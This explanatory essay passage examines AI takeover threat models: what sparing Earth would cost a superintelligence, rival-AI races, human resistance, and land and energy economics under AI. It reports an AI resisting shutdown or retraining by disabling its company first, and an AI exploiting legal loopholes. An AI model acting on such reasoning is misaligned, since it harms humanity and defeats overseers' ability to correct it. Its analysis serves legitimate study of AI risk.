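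Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who formerly led a team at OpenAI, guessed in a 2023 reply to Soares that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by something more like a month than a year. He thought the delay would be hours or days under the much faster growth that he associates with MIRI. He estimated that the extra resources an AI could get by killing everyone were between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. By Ord's figures, these fractions correspond to delays of about five years and two days, respectively. Christiano also considered climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more important danger than a Dyson swarm.

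Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, reached similar numbers in September 2025. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and the discussion below it, he distinguished three things an AI might preserve.

| What the AI preserves | Likely delay | Share of resources given up |
|---|---|---|
| People as software, after scanning their brains | the time needed to collect and scan everyone | perhaps a trillionth |
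| People in shelters, with the Earth wrecked | probably under a month, very likely under a year | well under a billionth |
| The Earth in a livable state | probably under a year | probably under a billionth |

An AI might therefore boil the oceans and still keep people alive. It could let industry grow at full speed until it could build shelters, pause to move people into them, and then let industry resume growing. Many people would regard the scanning option as death, and Greenblatt does too if the person would still object after thinking it over.

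He then estimated what would happen if AIs seized effectively all power. He thought there was about an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. After allowing for AIs that cared much more, or that didn't want rapid growth, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity at about 25%, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone. Counting deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that wanted to kill people, he expected about half of humanity to die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

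These estimates are judgements. Greenblatt called the post "pretty low-effort notes", and in the discussion he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. The estimates of delay have some physics behind them, much more than the estimates of what an AI would want.

### Does caring a little mean paying a little?

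Christiano and Greenblatt both rely on the idea that an AI might care slightly about people, and that this would be enough because leaving the Earth habitable would take such a small share of its resources. Their critics answer that the share is small but the absolute amount is large. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagined that preserving the Earth meant giving up one galaxy. Even with billions of others, an AI could do an enormous amount with that one. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it toward apples.

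The disagreement is about the form of the AI's preferences as well as their strength. Take an AI that can reach 20 billion galaxies and would lose three by sparing the Earth. If it simply adds up what it values, it maximises

G + v

where G is the number of galaxies it gets and v is what humanity's survival is worth to it, measured in galaxies. It spares the Earth only if v is more than three. If humanity is worth a hundredth of a galaxy to it, which is still a billion stars, everyone dies.

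Now suppose that the AI gets less and less from each further galaxy it devotes to a purpose, and maximises

(1 − w) log x + w log y

where x is what it spends on its own projects, y is what it spends on people and w is how much weight it gives them. The best choice is to give people a share w of everything it has. If w is one billionth, their share is 20 galaxies, several times the price of sparing the Earth. Both of these AIs care about people a little, but only this one lets them live.

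Christiano cites human behaviour as evidence that caring might take the generous form. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more on protecting nature, avoiding harm to strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. Greenblatt adds that the AI would not need diminishing returns, because it might simply respect the wishes of existing minds. He says that even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain a galaxy.

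Soares doubts that this would carry over to AI. He expects that if an AI had a weak preference about humans, living people would not be the best way to satisfy it. People who say they love nature might, given enough power, end the suffering of wild animals and change the landscape to suit their taste. An AI that liked something about humans could similarly end up with a facsimile of humanity.

Others worry about how a small preference would work in practice. A commenter on the sunlight essay imagined an AI willing to pay $1 for your survival. Air, food and a safe place to live would all be expensive in an economy that was taking the Earth apart, so the dollar would not save you. If small preferences decide what happens, cruel ones matter too, and another commenter asked why an AI with a tiny wish to protect the weak could not also have a tiny wish to watch its enemies suffer.

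If each small cause took one part in five billion of an AI's resources, as a year's delay would, the AI could support five billion of them. The important question is whether living people would be among them. An AI is more likely to care about people than about an arbitrary cause such as a pile of stones, because people already exist and the AI has to decide what to do about them. People are also prominent in the text that today's AI systems learn from. These are reasons to doubt Soares's confidence, but they don't support a figure as precise as 85%. Greenblatt himself thought it only about 35% likely that an AI would care enough for its own reasons.

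### Payment by someone else

The rest of Greenblatt's optimism comes from the possibility that others would reward the AI for keeping people alive. The AI might meet, or expect to meet, aliens who care about humanity's survival, and keep people alive as something to trade. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as though they had struck a deal. For example, a kind civilization elsewhere might help AIs of the sort that spare their creators. Greenblatt estimated a 75% or so chance that trade of either kind would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about such deals and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He attributed perhaps 60% of his optimism to trade.

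Soares accepts that aliens might buy records of human brains, but he doesn't think this would save anyone in the ordinary sense, because the AI could kill people, keep the records and sell them later. He also sees no reason why buyers would choose us over other things, such as giant gold obelisks. Another commenter added that some buyers might want people frozen in their original state, while others might want a pleasant zoo.

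Greenblatt's answer is that anyone who pays because they care about people would probably want the AI to respect those people's wishes, and that this adds little to the price. That is reasonable, but the whole idea depends on buyers nobody has observed. The AI would also have to decide about the Earth early, before it knew whether such buyers existed. A probability of 75% seems too high for an incentive with so little evidence behind it. (Whether humans could pay for themselves by trading with AIs is a separate question.)

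### When sparing people becomes expensive

The small losses estimated above assume that the AI is patient. If it valued results 5% less for each year it had to wait, as a human investor might, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.4%. That loss is about 250 million times larger than it would be for an AI that cared only about how many galaxies it reached in the end. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, because much of the reward would come late, and the AI more willing to accept a deal with humans.

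Even patient AIs could lose more by protecting people if they have rivals. Suppose two rival AIs control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its industry every year. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, its rival becomes 6% larger. If they later divide the galaxies in proportion to their size, the AI that paused gets 48.6% of them instead of half. That loss, 1.4% of everything within reach, is nearly a billion times what it would have lost by pausing without a rival. If industry doubled every week, its share would fall below 5%. If the two fought a war that the larger side was sure to win, the AI that paused could lose everything.

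Two competing AIs might both prefer a world with people in it and still destroy the Earth, because either one would fall behind if it stopped alone. If both paused for the same month, neither would fall behind. But each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and they would need a way to restrain any third AI that hadn't agreed. Greenblatt counts a race as a threat only if the AIs fail to coordinate. Christiano thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

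Soares expects such contests to be short, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage over the rest. If he is right, races are less of a danger, and sparing people would soon mean giving up only the tiny amounts calculated above. Human survival would then depend almost entirely on whether the winning AI cared about people.

Even a caring AI might not leave the Earth habitable, however few resources that would take. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out very minor goals unrelated to their main work, even when these need very few resources, because they never get round to them. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might do better, but he leaves some chance that it wouldn't.

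### People would resist

In 2026 John Clark Levin, who had found much of Greenblatt's analysis useful, objected that it treats people as too passive. People would fight back if industry were heating the oceans, he argued, and would either stop the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a by-product while billions more survived, the AI would have to care enough about people to disempower them without killing them, but not enough to prevent mass deaths afterwards.

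Levin also argued that societies tend to hold together and then fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. He gave a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of humanity, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If AI took over, he expected about 89% of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of half.

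The airliner comparison is weak, since disasters that strike whole societies often kill an intermediate share of the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. But an AI, unlike a plague, would respond to resistance, so Levin's main point is a strong objection to any estimate that treats the dead only as victims of industrial growth. An estimate of what an AI would lose by sparing people has to include the risk of leaving opponents alive.

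That risk depends on how strong the AI is. Greenblatt argues that human coups usually kill few people, and that an AI that gains power slowly might avoid killings that would provoke a stronger response. Other commenters reply that coup leaders need people to rule over, but an AI might not. This difference matters most when the AI no longer needs human workers to run its supply chain.

Carl Shulman suggested that after the AI had won, it could assign several superintelligent police to every person using a negligible share of its resources. If each person's guards used 10 kilowatts, guarding eight billion people would take about 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. An AI on today's Earth could not do this, because it would need four times as much power as the whole world now uses. The danger from resistance would therefore be greatest while the AI was strong enough to kill most people but not yet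 strong enough to ignore them.

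## Ownership, trade and law in an economy run by AI

Suppose no AI ever wins such a contest. Courts and police still work, people and AIs both own things, and anyone who wants a wheat field has to buy or rent it. An AI that doesn't care about people could still leave them alone, because the penalty for stealing the field would be worse than the rent. But in a market, land, water and energy go to whoever pays the most, and a computing company may be able to pay far more than a farmer. People would keep what they need only if they earned enough, already owned enough, or had laws that kept some things off the market.

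### What comparative advantage promises

Economists have an old reason to expect people would still earn something. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They do so by each specialising in its comparative advantage, meaning whatever it gives up least to produce.

Noah Smith's essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* applies this to AI. In his example, a certain amount of computing can do an hour of medical work worth $1,000 or an hour of electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor produces $200 an hour and would produce only $50 as an engineer. (The $50 is not in Smith's essay.) If the AI sees the patients and the doctor does the engineering, they produce $1,050. If the doctor sees the patients and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200. The AI is five times better at her job, but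 she keeps it because the computing produces more value in engineering.

The example works because computing is scarce. If anyone could rent another processor for $2 an hour, no patient would need to pay more than $2 for an hour of the AI's medical work. The human doctor does a fifth as much work in an hour, so she could charge at most 40 cents an hour.

Smith answers that a richer society would find more uses for AI, so using it for medicine would always mean giving up something valuable. That is true only while builders can't add processors as fast as demand grows. He thinks they may not keep up, because the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Self-replicating industry could remove that obstacle, and rents for processors would then fall towards the cost of the electricity they use.

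A large processor draws about 1.5 kilowatts with its memory and cooling, so running it for an hour would cost 9 cents at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The doctor could then charge less than 2 cents an hour, or about 14 cents for an eight-hour day. Making her food in vats would take the 500 watts estimated earlier, or 12 kilowatt-hours a day, and would cost 72 cents, about five times her daily wage.

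Once energy is all that limits AI, people can live on wages only if a machine would use more energy to do their day's work than it takes to feed them. Cheaper energy would not help them, because their wages would fall along with their food bills. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, similarly expects energy to be the main factor in whether firms use people or machines for simple work. Some people would earn more because customers want a human, as chess fans still do, but Ricardo's argument about comparative advantage does not guarantee eight billion such jobs.

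*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models people and machines as two populations that share a fixed supply of land and energy. Each grows or shrinks according to how much its members consume. If machines can multiply on an income too low for people to survive on, they keep multiplying until people who live only by their labour die out.

Smith accepts that this could happen. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but cars made the land and labour devoted to horses more valuable for other purposes. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Smith therefore wants laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

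### Living on rent

Yudkowsky, too, accepts Ricardo's arithmetic, and works through an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But he objects that the arithmetic assumes both traders continue to exist. He points out that when Europeans reached the Americas, trading with the people who lived there was not always more profitable than taking their land. Similarly, he sees no reason why people would produce more of what a superintelligence values from $77 worth of sunlight than the superintelligence could itself.

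The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, own land, buildings and shares. If AI makes land more productive, landowners can charge more rent, even if nobody wants their labour. A person could live on very little property. At 30 watts of electricity per square metre, 17 square metres of solar panels would supply the 500 watts needed to make one person's food. Earth has 1.9 hectares of land per person, including ice and desert, which is about a thousand times that area.

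But most people own little or no land. *Four scenarios of job reducing AI* warns that new uses for land and energy could make housing and food prices rise faster than people's earnings. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that powerful people and institutions would have less reason to care about everyone else once they no longer needed other people's work.

The reply also assumes that owners can keep what they own. Native Americans held land, often under treaties with the United States, and settlers and the government took most of it anyway. So Yudkowsky's argument is strong against anyone who expects trade to protect people without law, but much weaker where courts can make an AI pay.

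Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that giving AIs rights would make it easier for humans and AIs to keep the peace. Under present law, a company can switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the company first, and the company has a reason to act before the AI does. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other's promise not to attack, because the victim of an attack might not survive to sue.

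One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might, for example, trade computing power for a cancer cure. Each bargain would be small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of them together would make peace between humans and AIs worth more than a victory that ended trade.

Salib and Goldstein concede that this requires people to have something worth buying, and argue that human labour will keep its value longer than many expect. Land and electricity may keep their value even longer, but an AI that can own property can also bid for farmland.

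### Bidding for a hectare

The hectare of wheat described at the start yields four tonnes of grain, which would sell for about $900. American farmers paid an average of about $400 per hectare to rent cropland in 2025, according to the Department of Agriculture.

Covered in solar panels, the same hectare would supply an average of 300 kilowatts, or 2.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would sell for $105,000. Most of the money would pay for the panels, but American solar companies often offer landowners around $2,000 to $4,000 per hectare, which is already enough to outbid wheat farmers.

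If the owner used the electricity on site, it could run 200 large processors. Rented out at $2 an hour, they would bring in $3.5 million a year. That doesn't mean a builder would pay millions for the field, because the same processors would earn the same money elsewhere. The most a builder would pay is what the field saves compared with the next-best site:

highest rent = 300 kW × (yearly cost per kW at the next-best site − yearly cost per kW here)

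Chips cost the same at both sites, so the comparison leaves them out. The earlier estimate for all other costs on Earth was about $1,500 per kilowatt each year. The table shows the highest rent for a site on Earth when all other ground is full and the next-best site is in orbit, if the computing is worth its cost.

| Yearly cost per kilowatt in orbit | Highest rent for the hectare | Who gets the field |
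|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,550,000 | computing company |
| $2,000 | $150,000 | computing company |
| $1,550 | $15,000 | computing company |
| $1,501 | $300 | wheat farmer |
| $1,500 or less | nothing | wheat farmer |

The wheat farmer can outbid the builder only if using the field saves the builder less than $1.33 per kilowatt each year, which is under a tenth of one per cent of the cost of the site. A market would therefore save farmland only if building in space became almost as cheap as building on the farm.

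At present the next-best site is usually other land, which keeps most rents low. If building on a bare hillside costs only $10 more per kilowatt each year, nobody will pay more than $3,000 a year for the wheat field. The same rule explains why some land is already extremely expensive. In 2025 a developer paid $615 million for 97 acres in Leesburg, Virginia, in the world's largest cluster of data centres. At 5% interest, that price is equivalent to a rent of about $780,000 per hectare each year. Such land has planning permission, fibre-optic cables and a good prospect of grid power, which the hillside lacks. Permitted land near existing power lines is a fixed inventory, as a Fair Observer commentary puts it, and so are water rights in the dry American West.

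*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery (2022)* suggests that AIs could buy uninhabited land or put their computers and power plants underground. Building underground might save farmland, but the computers would still need cooling because rock conducts heat very slowly. Three hundred kilowatts of heat under one hectare would be more than three hundred times what normally rises through that much ground, and the builder would have to pump most of it to the surface.

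As farmland became scarce, the price of grain would rise and farmers could bid more. One hectare feeds about twenty people. If each could pay $2,000 a year for grain, the farmer would take in $40,000 a year and could outbid a builder who saved less than about $130 per kilowatt. The farmer's bid therefore depends on how much hungry people can pay. Smith notes that cash crops for distant buyers are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century.

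Even well-off people might not keep the wheat field. If food from vats became cheap, 300 kilowatts of solar panels on land that now feeds twenty people could power enough vats to feed 600. Wild plants and animals are in a weaker position because they can't bid for land. A forest stays standing only if its owner, a charity or a government gives up the rent the land could earn.

Cheaper sites in space would protect the field but make its owner poorer. A farmer who had collected $150,000 a year in rent from a computing company would go back to growing wheat. She would still have food, but a city that had lived on such rents would need another source of income.

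### Thompson's patient autocrat

An AI might be too strong for any court to restrain. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans proves that in a world without law, an AI takes everything if it is stronger than everyone else and always gains from having more. However, his model divides up a fixed stock of resources that nobody has to produce.

Thompson (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* by adding production. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce and own. If people can punish theft, and doing so harms them less than the theft does, the superintelligence buys the zinc. Thompson then removes the people's advantages one at a time.

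If the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory. It may therefore take only a little, to stop them leaving. If there are no rivals and nowhere to go, it may still tax people instead of robbing them, because those who lose everything stop producing. It does so when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the superintelligence gains by taking everything this year, s is what it then gets in each later year, and T is what it gets every year from a tax. The discount factor δ is the value it puts on a gain next year, as a fraction of the same gain now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the superintelligence taxes people rather than taking everything when δ is at least two thirds. Thompson expects it to be patient, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He adds that designers who give AIs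 short-term goals to make them safer could encourage a powerful one to plunder.

In his bleakest case, the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People respond by making just enough zinc for themselves, so there is little worth stealing. A superintelligence with even modest patience may then pay in advance for more, because it can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But his result also requires people to be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use (s < T in his equation). Suppose that, after taking everything, the AI could use the land itself and get 50 a year from it. Seizing the land would then bring it more both immediately and in every later year, so even a very patient AI would do it.

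The other protections fail in the same case. People can take their skills to a rival, but not a hectare of ground. Refusing to work lets them withhold zinc, but it doesn't let them withhold sunlight. Thompson supports his assumption in a footnote, arguing that people would have a comparative advantage in mundane production because the superintelligence had better uses for its processing power. That again raises the question of whether the human doctor can earn more than her food costs. The model describes an early period well, when AIs still need human output, but it is of little use for a later one in which they want only the ground.

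### Companies with no customers

Even in a market with working courts, demand for computing might stop depending on what people want. In his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, an automated fund buys its shares, and its customers become the trucks that carry materials between other automated companies. Each step raises profits, but in the end the batteries aren't used for anything a person wants.

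In his simplest case, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could keep trading until they had filled the universe with steel and robots. Human wants would not limit this trade, so the value of more land and computing need not fall as those wants are met.

Alexander doubts that an economy would usually end up this way. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the bottom of the chain. A closed loop would form only by accident. He worries more about slow drift, because each of a hundred layers of companies could depart slightly from what the layer below wanted.

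Property law would also restrain such a loop, at least at first. The steel company needs ore and land, and a human landowner will want something other than mining robots in return. The loop can expand only if it sells something useful to outsiders or already owns the land. Leasing land would protect people better than selling it, because a company that owned its land would owe them nothing except taxes.

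Pueyo thinks competition would eventually remove the human shareholders as well. Firms grow by reinvesting what is left after they pay wages, taxes, replacement costs and returns to their owners. A firm that pays its owners less can grow faster, so firms owned by other firms, or by nobody, would tend to displace those that support households. On this view, wealthy owners are like parasites on much cleverer organisms, an arrangement that rarely lasts.

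Suppose two firms each earn 20% a year. One reinvests it all, while the other pays 5 percentage points to its owners and reinvests the rest. After twenty years, the first is 38 times its original size and the second 16 times. The second firm's owners are much richer than before, but they own a smaller share of the economy. This matters most when they buy things whose supply can't grow, such as land. If land rents rise 38-fold while their income rises 16-fold, they can afford less than half as much land as before.

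Nick Bostrom argued that even a tiny share of an astronomically large economy would make everyone rich. Pueyo answers that such a share would buy very little if food prices rose as fast as the economy grew. That is true of anything really scarce, but a careful owner could buy a home and some solar panels early and then live on a tiny fraction of each year's profits. A firm that paid out a thousandth of its profits would grow almost as fast as its rivals. The more serious danger is that owners would lose control of companies they could no longer understand.

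### What law can take off the market

A law can raise the price of land or prevent a builder from acquiring it at all. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for a data centre known as Project Blue, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The vote protected the city's water but didn't stop the project. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and switched to an air-cooled design. State regulators approved the project's electricity contract that December.

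Also in August 2025, a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning of about 850 hectares beside the Manassas Civil War battlefield because the county had not given residents proper notice of the hearing. Developers planned to build one of the world's largest groups of data centres there. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to pause large new data centres, but the governor vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill.

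Governments can also remove protection they have given. Protected areas cover about 17% of the world's land, and builders can't get them by offering more money while the rules hold. But in 2025 the British government approved a data centre on protected green-belt land near London after the local council had refused it. That July, President Trump ordered American agencies to offer federal land for data centres and speed up permits for them. As computing made land more valuable, governments would face more pressure to make similar decisions.

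If a council taxes the wheat field according to what a data centre would pay for it, the farmer may not be able to afford to keep it, even though nobody can force her to sell. Many American states avoid this by taxing farmland on its value as farmland.

Some places already give people priority over computers for electricity. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to cut their demand during grid emergencies. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the regulator decided in December 2025 that new ones must provide generators or batteries to match their demand. Reserving 500 watts of electricity per person for food would take 4 trillion watts. That is a fifth of the world's current energy use, but only 0.003% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

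A limit on heat could protect the climate and give people an income. Suppose governments capped the extra heat from industry at 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, and auctioned permits for it. If computing in orbit cost $500 more per kilowatt each year than on Earth, and industry wanted every permit, the auction would raise up to $600 trillion a year. Shared equally, that is $75,000 per person. If the cost difference fell to $1, the permits would raise only $150 per person, but industry would also have little reason to compute on Earth instead of in orbit.

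Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that governments could, under plausible conditions, compensate people who lose from AI with taxes that don't discourage production. Land is the textbook example, because taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Permits for a fixed amount of heat would work the same way.

Someone must be able to enforce all these rules against companies run by very capable AIs. In Alexander's example, a company wants to pave the Amazon and has been told to obey local law. If Brazil bans paving, the company has a reason to look for a loophole, and a superintelligent company would probably find one. A cap on total heat would leave fewer loopholes than a list of forbidden projects, since satellites can measure how much energy the Earth gives off. Regulators would still have to be able to shut down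 whoever exceeded the cap.

### Nobody can sell the Moon

No one owns the cheaper sites in space, so there is no one to pay for them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, forbids nations from claiming the Moon, an asteroid or a planet by declaring sovereignty or by using or occupying it. Most lawyers think this also prevents companies from owning land there, because no government could grant them title.

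A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The United States and its partners in the Artemis Accords, an agreement on exploring the Moon, say that mining is not in itself a claim to territory. Other countries dispute how far that principle extends. A company that mined a few hectares of the Moon could reasonably say it had claimed no territory, but that would be hard to argue for a company that took apart a whole planet.

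Because nobody owns sites in space, they are cheaper for a builder than land on Earth. SpaceX needed a licence for its million satellites, but it didn't have to buy their orbits. Free sites in space would lower the rent that anyone would offer for a wheat field. But without owners, nobody could slow the builders down by refusing to sell or by charging a high price. A company with no secure title would also have a reason to mine as fast as it could.

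If collectors around the Sun began to block its light, the people most affected might be on Earth. Farmers don't own the sunlight that will reach their fields next year. The Outer Space Treaty requires countries to pay due regard to one another's interests, and a 1972 convention makes a country liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground. No court has decided whether shade would count as damage. The treaty also makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space, so a farmer would need her own government to bring the claim, and the company's government would still need the power to make it move its collectors.
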